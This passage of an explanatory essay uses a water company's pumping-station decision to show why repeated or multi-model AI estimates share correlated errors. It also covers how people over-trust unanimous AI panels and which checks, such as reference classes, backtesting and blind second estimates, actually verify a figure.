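Suppose all three had also used an old price list that took £500,000 off every estimate. Their average would be £4.2 million, which misses by £600,000. Averaging still cancels most of the engineers' separate errors, but it doesn't remove the £500,000 error from the price list, even with thirty engineers using the same list.

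Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an exact formula for this:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

With the old price list, the figures (in millions of pounds, squared) are 0.36 = 0.74 − 0.38. The last term measures how much the estimates differ. If everybody gives the same number, that term is zero and the average is only as accurate as each estimate, so averaging gains nothing, whether the estimates are all right or all wrong.

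Even with people, the benefit of averaging forecasts varies. Douven (2026) notes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that in recent analyses of professional forecasts, the average was often only modestly better than the forecast of one person picked at random.

### Counting independent estimates

The effective number of estimates is how many independent estimates would be worth as much as a given set of correlated ones. For N estimates it is:

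effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between the errors of any two estimates, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each estimate's error has variance s², the average of N correlated estimates has variance s² × (1 + (N − 1)r)/N, and the average of M independent ones has variance s²/M. The effective number is the value of M that makes these two variances equal.

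| Correlation of errors | 5 estimates | 30 estimates | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 30 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.591 (different small models) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.906 (one small model, asked repeatedly) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The last column is 1/r, the upper limit that the effective number of independent answers approaches. Thirty answers from one small model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and answers from five different small models are worth about 1.5.

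Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) report the correlations of 0.591 and 0.906 in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi questions from 15 small open models. They grouped copies of the same model into teams of 2 to 30. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high could cancel one ten times too low.

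On any one question, the copies' answers scattered independently around the model's usual answer. But that usual answer was often far from the truth, and all the copies shared its error. For the typical model, this shared error accounted for 90.6% of the variation in errors. Teams of thirty therefore had only slightly lower error than a single copy, by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. If the answers had scattered around the true value, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%.

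Fortuna and Bertalanič also had the copies debate. Each copy saw its teammates' answers and revised its own, twice. Disagreement within teams of five fell by 93%, but the shared error fell by only 0.9%. Total error was 2.1% lower than a single copy's, and the debate took fifteen times as much computation. In a second set of runs, copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved about as much. A software fault had shown some copies a garbled version of a teammate's answer, but leaving out the affected teams did not change these results. A board that reads a transcript of AI agents settling on one figure could easily mistake their convergence for greater accuracy.

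More disagreement didn't help either. When the researchers made four of the models answer more randomly, disagreement roughly quadrupled, but the teams' error changed by about 1% at most.

Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test larger commercial models or reasoning models. Their correlations also depend on the questions they used. The answers ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, which left room for very large shared errors. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, the correlation for repeated answers was lower, at 0.73, and one model's teams cut their error by 21.7%. The correlation for estimates of construction costs or pump failures could be quite different from 0.906.

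The correlation between a model's answers can change what the water company should do. Suppose, as before, that one chat model's estimate of 2% should get a weight of 0.2 against the 4% failure rate in the company's records. If weights are based on the size of past errors, n independent estimates of the same quality should get a combined weight of n/(n + 4). A manager who asks the model thirty times and treats the answers as independent would give them a weight of 0.88, which makes the final estimate 2.2%, and the company would wait. If the thirty answers are only as informative as 1.1 independent estimates, their weight should be 0.22. The final estimate is then 3.6%, and the company should replace the station now.

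To justify waiting, the board would need the equivalent of more than 12 independent estimates. The effective number of independent estimates can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between the models' errors. However many models the board consulted, it couldn't get enough unless r were below about 0.08.

### Do stronger models make different mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. They compared models in pairs, using only multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong, so that agreement on right answers didn't count. Among 71 models on a leaderboard run by Stanford University, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with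 13% for random picking.

Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as expected. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so students would also share more mistakes than random picking would produce. The link between accuracy and shared errors is more worrying, since it suggests that as models improve, their remaining mistakes become harder to catch by asking another model.

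Agreement can still be evidence when errors are correlated. For example, two models might each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, with both right on 70% of questions and both wrong on 10%. If they choose the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, they agree on 76% of all questions. When they agree, their answer is right 92% of the time, compared with 80% for either model alone. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, it would be right 98% of the time.

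Adding more models doesn't eliminate the errors they share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives a minimum error rate for panels whose members all share some source of error. By the paper's formula, an unlimited number of models that are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between their underlying errors, would still get about 12% of true-or-false questions wrong.

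*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. That would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. However, the correlation is hard to interpret, because errors on yes-or-no questions can be correlated even when no forecaster has made a mistake. If three forecasters each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, they all miss by the same amount whichever way it lands, so their errors are perfectly correlated. Stronger evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of that bias in place. All three models are old, and some had probably seen some of the outcomes in training.

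### Why agreement sometimes justifies more confidence

When people agree, the best combined forecast can be more extreme than any individual forecast. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, explain this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. One is picked at random and flipped, and it lands heads. A forecaster who sees this should give a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. Suppose a second forecaster also says 2/3. If both saw the same flip, the right combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw different flips of that coin, it has landed heads twice, and the right answer is 4/5. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so nobody can choose between 2/3 and 4/5 without knowing whether they saw the same flip.

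Extremising means pushing an average forecast away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) justifies this partly because forecasters have different evidence, and partly because random errors near the ends of the scale pull an average towards the middle. Somebody whose considered view is 98% can err downwards by a lot but upwards by only two points. Using the median avoids this second problem.

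How much an average forecast should be extremised (made more extreme) depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast of close collaborators needs little extremising, while the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot. The right amount has to be estimated from past forecasts with known outcomes.

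Suppose old stations have a 4% chance of failure, according to the company's records. One engineer inspects the pumps and lowers the estimate to 2%. Another, who doesn't know about the inspection, checks the power supply and also lowers the estimate from 4% to 2%. Each has found a separate reason to halve the risk, so together they support an estimate of about 1%.

The five chat models are more like people who saw the same coin flip. They learned from much of the same public text, and the manager pasted the same two lines about the pumps into each one. If the board treated their answers as five separate reasons to halve the risk, it would put it at about 0.1%, even though nobody had learned anything about the station beyond those two lines.

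### Asking one model for several estimates

People can improve a guess by making a second one and averaging the two. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite experiments in which this helped, though less than averaging the guesses of two different people. Averaging their own guesses helped more when people reconsidered the question from a different starting point.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested a similar method on six model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model gave either a single estimate or five weighted estimates in one reply. One question described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2% as its single estimate, and its five estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% had a weighted average of 1.925%.

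The five-estimate format brought no consistent improvement on tests of well-known biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. In a follow-up experiment, asking for weights raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for several estimates without them. The increase came from asking for the weights rather than from applying them, since using them in the average instead of counting every estimate equally changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

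When a person makes a second guess weeks later, they may remember different facts. When a model writes five estimates in one reply, it produces each one with the earlier ones already in the text, so the five may be little more than a spread around the first. Separate conversations avoid that problem but don't remove errors common to all the estimates, as the repeated mistakes in Meyer and colleagues' test showed. Jhang's tests mostly covered constructed problems, so they don't rule out a benefit for forecasts of real events.

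### How people respond to a unanimous panel

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people use advice from several AI systems. Their 348 participants each judged 50 profiles, predicting whether a person earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would want a second date. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

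In two of the three tasks, participants gave better final answers with three advisers than with one. In the income task, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers brought no further gain. The table covers cases in the three-adviser groups where a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Majority wrong: kept own right answer (unanimous panel) | Majority wrong: kept own right answer (split panel) | Majority right: switched to it (unanimous panel) | Majority right: switched to it (split panel) |
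| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Unanimity made people more likely both to accept good advice and to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. Following a unanimous panel was generally sensible, because such panels were right more often than the participants. But on the income task, when all three advisers were wrong, people who had started with the right answer kept it only about a fifth of the time. A single dissenter made people more willing to trust themselves. In panels of five, one dissenter significantly reduced switching in two of the three tasks. After a three-to-two split, people were no more accurate than before the advice.

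A panel of AI advisers that is unanimously wrong looks the same to a board as one that is unanimously right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their unanimous answer is right 98.6% of the time. If all five are effectively copies of one adviser, it is right only 70% of the time. The paper also cites experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as if they were independent, which would lead them to expect accuracy close to 98.6% even when the advisers' answers are correlated.

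Independent advisers should also disagree fairly often. The five advisers in this example, each right 70% of the time, would be unanimous on only about 17% of questions. If they agreed on nearly everything at that accuracy, they would have to be making many of their mistakes on the same questions. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two would dissent on 61% of questions, even though the majority would almost always be right. A few dissenting answers are therefore no reason to dismiss a large panel.

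Disagreement can be more useful to the board than agreement. If two chat models given the same material produce estimates of 2% and 8%, at least one estimate is wrong. The 2.5% threshold lies between them, so the board knows that the choice of model could decide the outcome.

### When mixing models helps

Leading forecasting systems, including Cassi's, combine several models even though extra answers add so little. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic studied how best to do this. They tested all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

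Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but it was the hardest to replace. Removing it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. The researchers used the same questions to choose the best team and to score it, so the size of the gains may differ on new questions.

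Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether two weaker models could match a stronger one. They divided 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups and fitted each pair's weights on half of the questions. On the other half, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups. However, this result is for the best pair in each group, which nobody could have identified in advance. With fitted weights, 28% of all 1,121 pairs matched or beat the strongest model, compared with only 6% with a simple average. Combining more than three models brought no further improvement.

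Simple averages do much better when they only have to be at least as accurate as both members of the pair, which they were in about two thirds of cases. Fortuna and Bertalanič found something similar with small models. Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of one model, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. A company that knows which model is best on its kind of question may therefore gain little from a simple average, but one that doesn't know can reasonably average several models, because the average's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error.

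Fitted weights can do more because they use past outcomes as well as the forecasts. Peng and colleagues let the weights add up to more or less than one, so if two models had both been too high in the past, the combination could correct for it. They found that such corrections to individual models did not generally explain the whole gain. Douven fitted weights for 15 models on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 newer ones. The combination beat every individual model and every simple average, apparently because it used the differences between the models. The models still did much worse than the prediction market that supplied the questions.

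A good combined system can be trusted because its past estimates have been scored, and any errors its members share make that record worse. The manager's five chat models have no such record as a group, and their agreement can't replace one.

The manager could still make their answers more informative. Xu and colleagues report that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model, and that giving each AI agent different evidence kept them from simply following one another. The manager could give one model the pump log, another the power-supply records and a third the failure history of similar stations. If each lowered its risk estimate based on its own file, their agreement would be better evidence than five answers based on the same two lines.

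## What counts as verifying an estimate

Verifying an estimate means comparing it with evidence that could show it to be wrong and that does not come from the estimate. The company's breakdown records meet both conditions, because they might show that similar pumping stations fail twice as often, and no chat model wrote them. Getting the same 2% from five chat models does not verify it, because the figure still hasn't been compared with anything that happened at a pumping station.

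Proofreading can catch missing words and figures that should match but don't. It doesn't verify an estimate, because it won't catch a wrong figure that is repeated consistently.

A plausibility check, which tests whether a number is about the right size, does a little more. It would have caught the error when the Veterans Affairs tool valued a $35,000 contract at $34 million. But it can't establish whether an old station's failure rate is 2% or 4%, because both are plausible, and the company should wait at 2% but replace the station at 4%.

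Asking the model whether it is sure fails the second condition, because the reply comes from the same model that produced the estimate. A low confidence rating is still a reason to look further. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots and found that asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. Nearly 95% said they checked answers some of the time, most often by searching online or reviewing the chatbot's sources, but only 14 people said they always did. In separate interviews with eight users, one took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer.

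### Hard cases

Suppose the chat model presents £4.37 million as 1,150 square metres at £3,800 per square metre, and cites an industry price guide. The manager searches for the guide and finds that it exists, which verifies only the title. The manager then opens it and sees that £3,800 is the price for office buildings. The figure might still be right for a pumping station, but the citation doesn't support it. Warren and colleagues note that chatbots sometimes misrepresent real sources as well as inventing them. To verify a number from its source, the reader has to find the passage and confirm that it gives the same figure for the same kind of thing, in the same place and period.

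A second document may also repeat a figure taken from the first. If a colleague's spreadsheet gives the failure rate as 0.02, it isn't independent support if the colleague copied that figure from the manager's file last year.

Repeating the multiplication of 1,150 by 3,800 counts as verifying the arithmetic, even though both numbers come from the estimate, because the rules of arithmetic don't come from the model. It doesn't verify the cost, so people who report a check should say whether they verified the arithmetic, the price or the floor area.

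The 2% chance of failure is harder to verify, because nobody can compare it with the outcome before the board decides. Beforehand, the company can find out how often similar stations fail, and how often stations failed after this model had given them a 2% chance.

### Sources and arithmetic

The manager first traces each input to its original document and compares the figures. The floor area should match the site drawings, and the price should match a recent contract for a similar building. This check finds invented sources, old prices and miscopied figures. It can't find a cost that the model left out, such as temporary pumps during construction, because a missing item has no source to look up. An engineer can reduce this risk by listing the expected costs before reading the model's list.

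The manager may find nothing to trace for the 2% except two pasted lines about the pumps. That is useful because it tells the board that the figure has no documented basis. If the model produces a calculation only after the manager asks for one, the calculation may have been built to fit the answer. The board can still use it if its inputs hold up, but should judge the calculation itself and disregard the original reply.

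Next, somebody should redo the arithmetic from the inputs without looking at the original working. This finds slips, wrong units and items counted twice, but not wrong inputs or a wrong method, such as pricing a pumping station by floor area when its cost depends mostly on the capacity of its pumps.

Reading through somebody else's calculation is a less reliable check than most people expect. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) covers nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people inspected spreadsheets and found, on average, 60% of the errors. In another study, experienced spreadsheet developers caught seven of the 14 types of error less than 40% of the time, and none of them found every error. Panko also cites a study in which experience made inspectors faster but no better at finding errors.

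In most such experiments, researchers planted the errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) used 44 spreadsheets containing 97 mistakes that students had made by accident. Other students found 56% of the mistakes, including 69% of the slips, such as mistyped entries, but only 48% of the errors in planning the calculation. Pricing the station by floor area would be a planning error. Two programs that flag suspicious cells found almost nothing, but these were simple tools from 2010, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

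An engineer's spreadsheet needs recalculating too. Panko reports that people working alone in 14 laboratory studies made mistakes in 3.9% of cells. If mistakes are independent, a result that depends on 25 such cells will be wrong 63% of the time (1 − 0.961²⁵ ≈ 0.63).

More inspectors find more errors, but each added inspector contributes less than if they all missed errors independently. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that people inspecting software alone find 40 to 60% of errors, and groups find 70 to 80%. Three independent inspectors who each found half the errors would together find 87.5%. The groups probably fall short because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

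### Changing the assumptions

A third check is to recalculate with a low and a high value for each input. If the floor area could be 10% smaller or larger, and the price could be from £3,400 to £4,200 per square metre, the station could cost between £3.5 million and £5.3 million. The budget ceiling is £5 million, so the board needs firm evidence for both inputs.

The same exercise draws attention to the cost of a failure, an input that nobody has questioned. At a 2% risk, early replacement is worth an extra £1 million if a failure would cost more than £50 million. The company has been using £40 million. If that figure leaves out compensation for flooded homes, the true cost could exceed £50 million, which would justify early replacement even though the 2% is right.

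Changing the assumptions shows which inputs most need verifying, but strictly it isn't verification, because the low and high values may be guesses too. It also misses anything outside the chosen values, including costs nobody thought of. In a more elaborate version, Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws thousands of combinations of inputs and records the results. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) argues that these simulations still tend to underestimate, because people build them from the details of the individual project.

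### Comparing with finished projects

The alternative is to start from what happened to similar projects, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called taking the outside view. Reference-class forecasting turns this into a procedure. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) gives three steps:

1. Collect similar finished projects. Twenty to thirty are usually enough to start.
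2. Work out how the outcomes varied, for example how far each project went over budget.
3. Adjust the new estimate accordingly, allowing for evidence that this project is more or less risky than the others.

The adjustment moves the best guess towards the average of past projects and widens the range around it. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives a railway example in which planners who accept a 50% risk of going over budget should add 40% to the usual estimate of construction costs. To cut the risk to 10% on a £4 billion line, they should add £2.7 billion, or about 68%.

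Such percentages apply only to estimates that people produced in the usual way. If the water company's engineers have typically been 15% too low, it makes sense to add 15% to their next estimate, but not to the chat model's £4.37 million. The model may have learned from final costs and need no correction, or it may be less accurate than the engineers.

The company can instead compare the model's figure with the final costs of finished stations. Suppose it has 20 of similar capacity (an invented example, like the station's other figures). Their median cost was £5.2 million in today's prices, and only three cost less than £4.4 million. The board should ask why this station would be one of the cheapest. If there is no good answer, it should plan for about £5.2 million, which is over the ceiling.

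Stations of the same age, with their 4% failure rate, already give the company a reference class for the chance of failure, but another class could give a different answer. Suppose the 4% comes from 40 failures in 1,000 station-years (one station running for one year), and that stations with the same make of pump as this one account for 300 of those station-years and five of the failures, a rate of 1.7%. The 4% rate supports replacing the station, while the 1.7% rate supports waiting. The stations with the same pump resemble this one more closely, but with only five failures, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to almost 4%. Someone should choose the class before looking at its failure rate, because otherwise it is too easy to pick one that agrees with the 2% estimate.

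Some projects have no useful reference class. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) warns that reference class forecasting doesn't apply to a radically different design. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that the method can miss unprecedented extreme outcomes, and that finding projects with valid data is the hardest part of using it.

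### Testing the model on old questions

A reference class shows how often stations fail, but not how well the model distinguishes the stations that will fail from those that won't. The fifth check is to give the same model, with the same prompt, questions about past years that the company can already answer from its records. One question per station per year, for 200 stations over five years, would provide 1,000 questions. Before starting, the company should write down what result would count as evidence against the 2% estimate.

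Suppose the model estimates a failure risk of about 2% in 250 of the 1,000 cases, and nine of those 250 stations failed. That is a failure rate of 3.6%, which is above the 2.5% threshold. If the true risk were 2%, there would be about a 7% chance of nine or more failures, so the test isn't conclusive. It still supports replacing the station, and it is stronger evidence than a well-written paragraph in favour of waiting.

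This test finds estimates that are regularly too high or too low. It also finds ranges that are too narrow, which conformal adjustment can widen. It can't detect a fact that is new this year, such as a cracked casing, or a change in conditions that makes the old cases a poor guide.

The choice of cases can bias the result. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down. Journalists write less about it afterwards, so a test that draws its questions from later news will include too few about companies that closed. Similarly, a water company that picked its cases from today's list of stations would miss any it had demolished after a failure, so it should use the list from the start of each year.

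The files can also contain the answer, for example if somebody updated a maintenance summary after the breakdown. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* describes a method that breaks a model's reasons into individual claims and works out when each became known. An analyst could do this by hand for a sample of forecasts.

Another precaution is to give the model only a station's name and the year, and ask whether the station failed. A model with no inside knowledge should do badly. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) used a similar test on models that read central-bank statements, giving them only a date and asking about the economy. The paper warns against comparing such answers with random guessing, because a model that hasn't seen the outcome may not guess at random. It also found that a single year had too few differing outcomes to show whether a model remembered individual quarters. A company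 with only three or four failures on record would have the same difficulty.

### A second estimate from someone who hasn't seen the first

For the sixth check, an engineer gets the question and the records but not the AI's figure. The engineer writes down an estimate with reasons before comparing it with the AI's. If the engineer arrives at 5%, the difference doesn't establish which estimate is right, but the engineer's reasons can help locate the disagreement. For example, the engineer may have counted a flood that was missing from the manager's two lines. This check is good at finding omissions because the engineer builds a separate list of what matters. It misses errors that both estimates share, such as those caused by an outdated price list.

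The engineer should make an estimate before seeing the AI's figure, which can otherwise replace the engineer's own judgement. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a smaller effect among people who interpreted X-ray images before seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points. The images, readers and feedback differed between the two experiments, so the order of judgement and feedback may not explain the whole difference in results.

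People aren't always more accurate when they give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9 points. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the clinicians lost little accuracy by starting from its answer.

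The reason to get the engineer's estimate first is therefore to have something to compare with the AI's, whether or not estimating first makes the engineer more accurate. The AI shouldn't be given the engineer's estimate either. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% when it hadn't. A clinician who took that overlap as confirmation would often have been reading their own answer repeated back to them. A manager who types "our engineer thinks 2%, do you agree?" runs the same risk.

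### Aids to checking

Designers have tried to make people check advice more carefully, for example by requiring them to give their own answer before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tested this in 2021 as a form of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its answer.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, included this step in an experiment with 400 people that also tested three further aids. In one task, participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, saw advice from GPT-4o, and estimated again. The researchers set the advice at levels from far too low to far too high. Some participants saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the information, some saw advice with uncertain words highlighted, and some saw advice without the last step of the calculation, so they had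 to work out the number themselves.

In the table, reliance means moving more than 1% of the way towards the advice. Advice is "better" or "worse" relative to the participant's own first estimate.

| Aid | Relied on better advice | Did not rely on worse advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91% | 15% |
| Disclaimer | 91% | 22% |
| Highlighting | 93% | 23% |
| Last step missing | 67% | 43% |

Only the missing step made a statistically significant difference here. It led people to resist more bad advice but also to ignore more good advice. Across all groups, the average error was 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it. Always choosing the closer of the two estimates would have cut it to 29.0%. On a second task, a set of logic questions, the disclaimer helped people follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a disclaimer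 they see every day.

Highlighting had a much larger effect in an experiment where people could check what they saw. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to choose the car with more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, which had 90 people, those using an AI search tool took about half as long as those using an ordinary search engine and were about as accurate on easy comparisons. On a comparison the tool tended to get wrong, 47% of the AI search users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the ordinary search users.

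In a second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool, which marked doubtful numbers in red for some of them. On the hard comparison, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting and 53 to 58% did with it, depending on whether the tool also marked high-confidence numbers in green. The improvement came largely from people searching again because of the highlighting.

Spatharioti and colleagues set up their experiment in a way that favoured highlighting, though. The tool's errors were likely to come with low confidence, and follow-up searches drew on correct measurements. Highlighting based on the model's confidence wouldn't mark an error made with high confidence. The tool also ran on GPT-3, which is far less capable than current models. Still, the contrast with the jars suggests that a red mark helps most when it points to a particular number and the reader can look it up. Marking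 the £3,800 would help a manager who has the contracts to hand.

Showing a model's uncertainty can also discourage people from checking outside sources. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw uncertainty for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

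Showing people uncertainty for each reasoning step led them to click a link for 32% of answers instead of 56%, and to search the web for 25% instead of 34%. One participant who saw uncertainty for each step skipped these checks because the tool seemed to have summarised everything important. Showing uncertainty for each word led people to agree with the model 73% of the time instead of 67%.

None of the displays made people more accurate. People who saw uncertainty for each step were right 65% of the time, about the same as those who saw none, so the checks they skipped may not have helped much on such hard questions. But the uncertainty scores came from the model, so a board that reads "confidence in pump age: 90%" and doesn't open the maintenance log is relying on another of the model's estimates instead of verifying the first.

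Practice at judging the evidence first doesn't seem to fix this. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of 552 adults who practised on ten health claims. Some saw the AI's answer before the evidence and others saw it after. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without AI. Those who had seen the evidence first did no better, and the difference slightly favoured the other group. The AI's answers had all been correct, so participants could not learn from catching its mistakes.

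The order in which people see the evidence and the AI's estimate may matter more at the moment of decision. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries swayed people's opinions of products more when shown before user reviews than after them. The reviews had the same influence in either order. A board paper could therefore put the breakdown records ahead of the AI's estimate.

### What a second AI can check

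A second chat model asked "is 2% right?" gives another estimate, which may share the first one's errors. It is more useful for questions that a document or a calculation can settle. The manager can give it the price guide, the site drawings and the breakdown log, none of which the first model had. The manager can then ask whether the guide gives £3,800, for what kind of building, in which year and on which page, so that anyone can check the answer. For the arithmetic, the model can write and run a short program, which the analyst can rerun with different inputs.

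A model can also read the files of 200 stations and list every failure, which would take a person weeks. Somebody should then check a random sample of the entries against the original files. If one entry in ten were wrong, a sample of 30 would have only about a 4% chance of containing no errors, so an error-free sample of that size is good evidence that the list is mostly right.

None of the trials above tested a second AI with new material. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* came closest. It tested an aid that included ratings from three other models, and the aid improved physicians' scores. The case for using a second AI to check sources and arithmetic therefore rests mainly on how easily a person can confirm its answers.

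The second AI should get each question in a new conversation, without the first model's conclusion. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined an AI system that judged several comments on a scientific paper in one conversation. After it misunderstood one paper's subject, it couldn't judge later comments on their merits, even those that described the paper correctly. On another paper, it rated three similar concerns as significant for nearly the same reasons, while experts consistently thought them marginal. With separate conversations, a mistake about the station's floor area can't affect the check on its price.

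## How much checking a decision warrants

Some checks on the 2% take an hour with the breakdown log, while others need an engineer to take the pumps apart. The water company can't do every check for every figure. A check is worth doing if it could change the company's decision and the expected gain from such changes exceeds the cost of the check.

### What an inspection is worth

Suppose that when this model gives a station a 2% chance of failure, it is right 80% of the time, and that the true risk is otherwise 10%. The average risk for such stations is:

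0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

At that risk, waiting costs £1.44 million on average, while early replacement costs £1 million. The company should therefore replace the station now, even though waiting would be the better choice if the 2% figure were correct.

Now suppose an engineer could find out for certain whether the risk is 2% or 10%. Even this perfect inspection wouldn't show whether the station will fail, only how likely it is to. In 80% of cases the engineer would find a 2% risk and the company would wait, at an average cost of £0.8 million. In the other 20% it would replace the station for £1 million. The expected cost with an inspection is:

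0.8 × £0.8 million + 0.2 × £1 million = £0.84 million

This is £160,000 less than replacing the station without inspecting it, so the company should pay up to £160,000 for the inspection. More generally:

value of a check = expected cost of the best decision without it − expected cost of deciding after it

This check is useful only if it shows that the company can wait to replace the station. If the engineer finds a 10% risk, the company will replace it, as it would have done without the check.

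A board that was about to wait would gain much more from the inspection. One time in five, it would spend £1 million to avoid an average loss of £4 million, so the inspection is worth £600,000 on average. But the board could gain £440,000 of that without an inspection, by replacing the 2% estimate with 3.6%, the rate supported by the model's track record. Inspecting the station would then add only £160,000, a little over a third of the gain from checking the track record.

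The £160,000 also depends on how much the true risks vary between stations. In the test on old questions, nine (3.6%) of the 250 stations with an estimate of about 2% failed, but many mixtures of risks would produce that rate. If half of the stations had a 2% risk and half 5.2%, a perfect inspection would be worth £100,000. If every station had a 3.6% risk, it would be worth nothing, because the company would replace the station whatever the engineer reported. The company would have to inspect a sample of stations to learn how much their risks differ.

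### Stakes, mistakes and delay

Higher stakes don't always make a check more valuable. In the table, only the cost of a failure changes.

| Cost of a failure | Best choice without an inspection | Expected cost without an inspection | Expected cost with a perfect one | Value of the inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £5 million | Wait | £0.18 million | £0.18 million | Nothing |
| £20 million | Wait | £0.72 million | £0.52 million | £200,000 |
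| £28 million | Replace | £1.00 million | £0.65 million | £352,000 |
| £40 million | Replace | £1.00 million | £0.84 million | £160,000 |
| £60 million | Replace | £1.00 million | £1.00 million | Nothing |

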